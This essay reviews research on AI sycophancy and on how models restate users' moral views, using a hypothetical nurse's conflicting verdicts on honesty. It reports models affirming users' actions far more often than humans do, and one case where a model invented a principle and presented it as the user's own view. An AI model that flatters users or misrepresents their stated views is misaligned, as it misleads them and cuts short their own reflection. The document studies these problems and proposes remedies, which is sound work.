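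None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate how much approval raised people's confidence from how much criticism lowered it. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so some participants who felt sure they were in the right may have been correct.

One exploratory result is more relevant to tidying. According to a 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, fewer than 10% of replies from the approving version of GPT-4o mentioned considering the other person's perspective, a much lower share than for the critical version. The researchers suggest that this may explain part of the effect, since people who think mainly about themselves are less inclined to make amends. This omission resembles leaving out Dana's rule about patients, because in both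 cases the missing item is the one that might make someone reconsider. But people who used the approving version also read that they had acted well, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that approval from the effect of the omission.

Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective, and a summary may seem more objective than advice because it looks like a record of what the person said. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things, so making a summary less gushing would probably not be enough to prevent these effects.

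### The 49% figure

The *Science* paper reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On open requests for advice, the preprint's table puts the human rate at 39.1% and the models' rates between 77% and 94%, averaging about 87%. That is a gap of 48 points, while in relative terms the models affirmed users more than twice as often. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by construction, so a relative increase is undefined. The paper gives differences or rates of 48%, 51% and 47% for its three sets of questions, and these average 49%.

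The percentages also leave out most replies. The researchers counted only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected what the user had done, because annotators couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. On the advice questions, this excluded 57% to 86% of the AI replies, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. When all replies are counted, about 25% of the models' and 12% of the humans' clearly approved. The models still approved about twice as often, but by this measure the gap is 13 percentage points.

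### Conversations that recommend nothing

A model can influence people's values without approving of anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 US adults three dilemmas from people seeking advice, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner was happy. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and filled in a values questionnaire. Before writing their second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The models were instructed to act as a thinking partner and never to recommend an action or argue for a value.

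People who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal values, relative to social ones, than people who had only read. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and was similar for all three models. It came mainly from values such as achievement and power. People did not report caring much less about others.

By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The people who had talked with a model had moved partway back towards their starting point. About a third of the gap closed because the comparison group had drifted towards them.

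Participants' advice was closer in wording and meaning to their own conversation than to someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so they evidently carried something from the exchange into their writing. But how much they carried over did not explain how far their values shifted. The extra few minutes they spent on the dilemma may have contributed to the shift.

Timing matters for any restatement a model writes at the end of a conversation. Rahman and colleagues warn that a values profile collected right after an exchange may partly record what the exchange brought to mind, and they suggest measuring again later. If an app saved Dana's profile just after a talk about her career, the profile could still give ambition a weight that she no longer gave it by her next shift.

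### The missing experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested approval, and Rahman and colleagues tested conversation about other people's problems. Neither team gave participants a summary of their moral views that was more coherent than what the participants had said, so the claim that such summaries cut reflection short remains an inference.

The experiment with paired cases could be adapted to test whether a tidied summary replaces people's own reflection. After the first round, some participants would read a plain list of their answers, and others would read a summary with an invented principle that made those answers look consistent. A count of the remaining inconsistencies in the second round couldn't distinguish reflection from adoption of the invented principle, since both would make people more consistent. Researchers would therefore need to give different people different principles.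 If people's new answers followed whichever principle they had received, the revisions would have come from the summary rather than from their own reflection.

### When tidying might help

A clear draft can give people something to disagree with. Dana might read that she tells the truth when it serves people, think "not with patients", and realise that she believes patients have a right to know however it affects them. A literal summary would be less likely to prompt that realisation. After all, Marius changed his mother's mind by putting a new case to her, not by repeating what she had said.

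This is a good reason for models to propose principles, but it doesn't require them to put those principles in the person's record. In the first row of the worked example's table, Dana can test the model's sentence as a theory against her own verdicts. It gets one of them wrong, and she can see which. Writing the same sentence into her record removes the verdict that would have counted against it. People also have to notice a problem before they can disagree. The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited AI paragraphs about their own opinions, and an omission is probably harder to notice than a false statement.

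Reflection also has to stop somewhere. Dana has patients to see, and she could spend years on a puzzle that has no solution. Beisbart, Betz and Brun's process also stops when no further adjustment improves the score. Campbell and Kumar, in a passage that Rehren and Blunden quote, say that a person who accepts an inconsistency gives up "any semblance of having a good reason for either of the responses". That seems too harsh for Dana, who may have good reasons for both verdicts and lack only an account of how they fit together. She can stop for now without pretending to have finished. A summary could help by telling her that she doesn't need an answer before her next shift, while keeping the question so she can return to it if a new case makes it urgent.

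The strongest objection in Dana's case is that people may need support before they can doubt themselves. Someone who feels attacked may defend a view they would otherwise have questioned. The experiment on real conflicts offers a partial answer, because its critical version of GPT-4o was also polite and empathic. People who talked to it were more willing to make amends than people who received approval, so they did not need the model to endorse what they had done. But Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, to limit distress. The result may not hold for someone who is grieving. If Dana had written to the model in the week her father died, comfort might have been all she could use, and the model could have comforted her without changing her rule about patients in anything it saved.

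## How to make and check a more faithful restatement

Counsellors often have to restate conflicting views. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a way of talking with people who have mixed feelings about changing something, such as their drinking. In one of its techniques, the double-sided reflection, the counsellor puts both sides into a single statement. *Interpersonal style should be included in taxonomies of behavior change techniques* gives a template in which the counsellor says that, on the one hand, the client would like to change but, on the other, would have to give something up.

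A double-sided reflection for Dana might be: "On the one hand, you think comfort doesn't excuse lying to a patient. On the other hand, you told your father a comforting lie, and you would do it again." This keeps both verdicts without suggesting a reason for the difference, but it needs another sentence to include her doubt.

Counsellors also use reflections that go beyond what the client said. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* distinguishes simple reflections, which repeat or rephrase, from complex ones, which infer or guess. The line about honesty as a form of care is a guess. A counsellor would make it to keep the client talking, and the client could correct it at once. The model instead presented it to Dana as a summary of her view.

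### Evidence from counselling

Reviews find that motivational interviewing has varying, small to moderate effects on substance abuse, according to *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*. That evidence is for the method as a whole, and there is much less evidence that double-sided reflections make clients feel understood and less resistant.

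*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. After a two-sided question, 36% of patients' statements favoured taking the medication and 19% went against it. After a question about not taking it, 8% favoured taking it and 58% went against it. Therapists may have asked about not taking the medication because the patient had just brought it up, so the question may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a restatement that mentions only one of Dana's verdicts could easily lead her to talk mostly about that one.

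Motivational interviewing isn't neutral either. *From concepts to treatment* explains that clinicians treat ambivalence as normal, but draw out arguments for change and avoid strengthening the arguments against it. Some counsellors exaggerate the case against change, a technique called overshooting. Meta-analyses cited in *A Change Talk Model for Abstinence* link clients' arguments for change to better outcomes and their arguments against it to worse ones. The method's successes therefore don't show that keeping both sides in view helps.

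Steering makes sense when someone has come for help with drinking less. Nobody has decided which way Dana should move, so a model could use the double-sided sentence without steering.

### A procedure for restating a view

A fuller restatement could go like this:

1. The person writes down their view before the model comments on it.
2. The model lists each commitment beside the words that support it.
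3. It keeps every hedge and notes how firmly the person holds each commitment.
4. It names any conflict by stating both sides, and leaves it unresolved.
5. It puts its own suggestions under a separate heading, including at least two rival principles that would explain the person's verdicts.
6. The person judges new cases on which those principles disagree.

For Dana, the list would have three entries:

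| Commitment | Her words | How firmly she holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort doesn't excuse lying to a patient | "Lying to patients is wrong, even when the lie comforts them" | Firmly, with no exceptions mentioned |
| She stands by the lie she told her father | "I would do it again" | Firmly |
| She doesn't know what separates the two cases | "I can't say what separates the two cases, and this bothers me" | An open question |

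The double-sided sentence would follow, and then the model's suggestions.

Listing commitments with their sources has the best support, since models made few mistakes when Sun and colleagues asked them to mark what a user had stated. But that test used everyday facts about invented people, and moral commitments may be harder to separate from guesses.

Some evidence supports having the person write first. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI paragraphs distorted writers less when the model had the writer's full paragraph. Du and colleagues found that instructions to keep hedges help only partly. Putting Dana's exact words beside each entry gives her a second chance to notice a missing hedge.

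The rest is a proposal, although the paired-case experiment in *Fallible but improvable* gives some reason to state both sides of a conflict together.

### Cases that separate rival principles

Suppose the model offers Dana three principles:

- Decisions: people need the truth while they still have decisions to make, and her father had none left.
- Role: a nurse owes patients the truth because she speaks for a hospital, and a daughter doesn't.
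- Wishes: a comforting lie is acceptable only to someone who would want it, as her father would have and most patients wouldn't.

All three principles fit her verdicts reasonably well, so her answer to which one sounds right would mostly reflect how well the model phrased them. New cases can distinguish between them. The table shows whether a comforting lie is acceptable under each one.

| New case | Decisions | Role | Wishes |
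|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with no decisions left has asked for comfort instead of bad news | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Her father has asked for the same, but must still choose whether to go home | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Her father has no decisions left, but has asked to hear everything | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |

Any two of these cases are enough to tell the three principles apart. If Dana calls the lie wrong in the first case and acceptable in the others, only the role principle fits. Five of the eight possible sets of answers fit none of the principles, and if she gave one of those, she would need to look for another principle. Someone answering at random would still match one of the three principles three times in eight, so a match is only modest support.

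Her rule about patients already implies an answer to the first case. Asking her about that case checks whether she meant the rule as broadly as she stated it. She should also be able to answer "I don't know", and the model should record that answer unchanged. It would be safer to show her the cases before the principles, so that she doesn't just apply whichever principle she liked best.

### Predicting judgments the model hasn't seen

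Someone can also test a restatement's accuracy by using it to predict the person's judgments about new cases. Unlike approval, the result doesn't depend on whether the person likes the text.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran a similar test on choices about money. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions telling an AI how to choose for them, and then choose between 13 similar pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the second set of choices from different kinds of information:

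| What the model knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices on harder questions predicted about as well as the written instructions. Choices on easy questions predicted less well, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way. For Dana, a couple of well-chosen cases might be as informative as a paragraph about her principles, but a case on which almost all nurses agree would not be worth asking about.

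The gaps are small. With no information about the person, the model got 65% right. Giving it the person's instructions added six points, and giving it their choices added nine. A test of Dana's restatement needs the same baseline, because a model could predict many of her answers just by assuming she is a typical nurse.

In one comparison, instructions written by Claude predicted people's choices better than instructions people wrote themselves, though Claude's were about six times as long and GPT-5.4's did no better than people's own. So a model that starts from Dana's verdicts might describe her better than she can, but it would still need to make clear to her that the description is the model's work.

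People were poor judges of whether their choices or their instructions represented them better. Ellis and Huang asked each person which to give an AI that would decide for them. Among those for whom one worked better, 56% picked the better one, which was not significantly different from chance. This is another reason not to treat a person's approval of a restatement as proof that it is accurate.

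The advantage of choices was largest for people who departed most often from the standard economic theory of rational choice. Dana's verdicts are also hard to capture in a single simple rule. But the comparison is loose, because lotteries differ only in prizes and probabilities, while two cases about lying to the dying can differ in ways nobody thought to list.

The study also suggests a problem with storing principles and verdicts together. When a person's choices and instructions led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If Dana's profile contained both her verdicts and a principle that contradicted one of them, a model might well follow the principle.

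### Decoys and planted errors

Another check is to have Dana pick her own profile out of several. The decoys would describe other nurses who also wrote about honesty and a dying relative, so the topic alone wouldn't reveal which was hers. Forer's personality sketch would fail because every student received the same one. Yun and colleagues came closer to this check with a blind comparison of values charts, but they gave people only two charts.

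A person guessing among five profiles is right 20% of the time, so one correct pick means little. Across 20 people, guessing would produce about four correct picks on average, and would produce nine or more only about 1% of the time. But people can recognise their own profile even when it is inaccurate. Dana would know "professionals owe people the truth, while families may put comfort first" as hers if no other profile mentioned a family. So some decoys should be altered versions of her own profile, such as one without the doubt.

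A planted error tests how carefully the person reads. For example, the model could change the statement that Dana can't explain what separates the two cases to say that she can. If she approved the list without noticing, her approval would be weak evidence that the other entries are accurate. If the model plants several errors, the share that the person catches also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Someone who catches half of the planted errors and also finds three real ones has probably missed about three more, if the real ones are equally easy to spot. Real errors may be harder to spot if the planted ones are all reversals, because a reversal is usually more obvious than an added principle. Some of the planted errors should therefore be additions and missing hedges.

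Hall and colleagues hid their reversals, but an app shouldn't do that with someone's ethics, because people sometimes come to hold the view they were tricked into defending. Dana should know beforehand that the list contains an error, and the model should correct it afterwards. The warning would make her read more carefully, which helps when the purpose is to find mistakes. Both checks are proposals based on experiments that had other aims.

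### Training models to consider other people

Better procedures would help less if models kept their habit of siding with the user. Prompts have had limited success against it, as Cheng and colleagues found with *ELEPHANT*. In October 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, proposed a training method that needs neither human ratings nor a stronger model. It works in five steps:

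1. A frozen copy of the model reads a request for advice and names three other people whom the user's actions could affect.
2. The model being trained writes ten replies, some of them from those people's perspectives.
3. The frozen copy judges whether each reply endorses the user or pushes back.
4. It then simulates whether the user and each of the three others would accept or veto that stance.
5. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

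For example, a researcher says they are very busy and asks whether AI can write their conference reviews. The model might name the people who submitted the papers, the organiser responsible for the reviews and the researcher's partner. A reply about prioritising self-care could satisfy the researcher but not the people who submitted the papers.

The main results cover four fairly small open models. The advice test measures the gap between how often the model endorses users' actions and how often humans do.

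| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human rate on requests for advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears people whom Reddit readers blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The researchers also measured over-criticism, which most work on sycophancy leaves out. They counted how often a model blamed people whom Reddit readers had cleared, and how often it blamed both sides of the same conflict. Training made Qwen3-8B, their main model, blame cleared people more often, although its verdicts were better overall. On two-sided conflicts, it blamed both people about as often as it cleared both, so its errors didn't lean towards criticism.

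Too much training would probably make a model harsh. On requests for advice, Qwen's endorsement rate fell from 83% after the first round of training to 70% after the second and 45% after the third, a little below the human rate of about 50%. The researchers had tuned the method in advance to match human replies. These rates cover only replies that took a clear stance, which made up 28% of the trained model's replies to these requests and 12% of the original model's.

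Training a model to take no stance worked badly. When one user wrote that they didn't love their girlfriend and had cheated on her, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid and never addressed the cheating. A restatement shouldn't judge Dana's view either, but it can still flatter Dana without passing judgment.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on advice and verdicts, and it might not make restatements more faithful. The simulated people judge whether a reply is acceptable to them, not whether it describes the user correctly. One of Dana's patients might well prefer a summary in which Dana never lies to anybody.

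Developers could adapt the idea by checking each candidate restatement against every commitment in the original account. Training would then favour restatements that keep all the commitments over those that contradict or omit any. A further check would catch invented principles by rejecting claims that have no support in the person's words and aren't marked as additions. Someone would have to compare the checker's decisions with human readings, since models sometimes misread hedges too.

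### What developers ask of their models

The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, addresses part of this problem. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what they seem to want to hear.

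*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that are closer to Dana's case. The Spec warns against optimizing for immediate approval and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may help users reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The reply to Dana did this by stating that she sees honesty as a form of care.

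The Spec's advice on context is less helpful here. By Mowshowitz's account, the advice is to use a person's history without overgeneralizing, and to work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but Dana can't correct a claim about her ethics that she never sees. A model could follow the advice for her preferred writing style and still tell her when its answer depends on a principle from her profile.

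Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not flatter people and should respect their right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. It should also interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Like OpenAI's rules, these apply to restatements but were not written specifically for them. A more specific rule could require a model to keep a user's stated doubts and label any principle it adds.

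Published rules also describe what a company is aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow it. A test of restatements would need the person's original account as well as the reply, because a reply such as "you see honesty as a form of care" looks harmless on its own.

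### Costs

The full procedure is slow. Dana's account is about 40 words long, and the table, the conflict, the three principles and the new cases would take several times as many. Few people who asked for help with an email would want that.

People may also like a more faithful restatement less. When Röttger and colleagues used reranking to make AI paragraphs more accurate, writers chose the AI paragraphs over their own less often. A company that judges its product by thumbs-up ratings would therefore have a reason to drop the procedure, even if it worked.

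A model told to look for conflicts may also invent them. Liscio and colleagues saw something similar when a model told to preserve an article's moral framing added framing to neutral passages. Suppose another nurse says that she never lies to patients and that she told her own father the truth. A model looking for conflict might suggest that she is torn between honesty and compassion, which she never said. Requiring the model to quote her for each side of a conflict would prevent some of this, and "no conflict found" should be an acceptable answer. Researchers could measure the problem by giving models accounts that contain no conflict and counting the conflicts they report, much as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues counted unfair blame.

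Pointing out a conflict can turn into a lecture, even when the conflict is real. If the model tells Dana "You contradict yourself about honesty," it accuses her of an error she may not have made, since her two verdicts concern different people. It can give her the same information by saying "You said both of these, and you said you can't explain the difference." She already knows about the conflict, so the model doesn't need to explain why consistency matters or press her for an answer.

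The effort should depend on how the text will be used. For a quick reply, it may be enough to keep Dana's hedges and leave out principles she didn't state. A profile that will influence advice for months, or an essay she will submit under her own name, justifies the full list and a few new cases.
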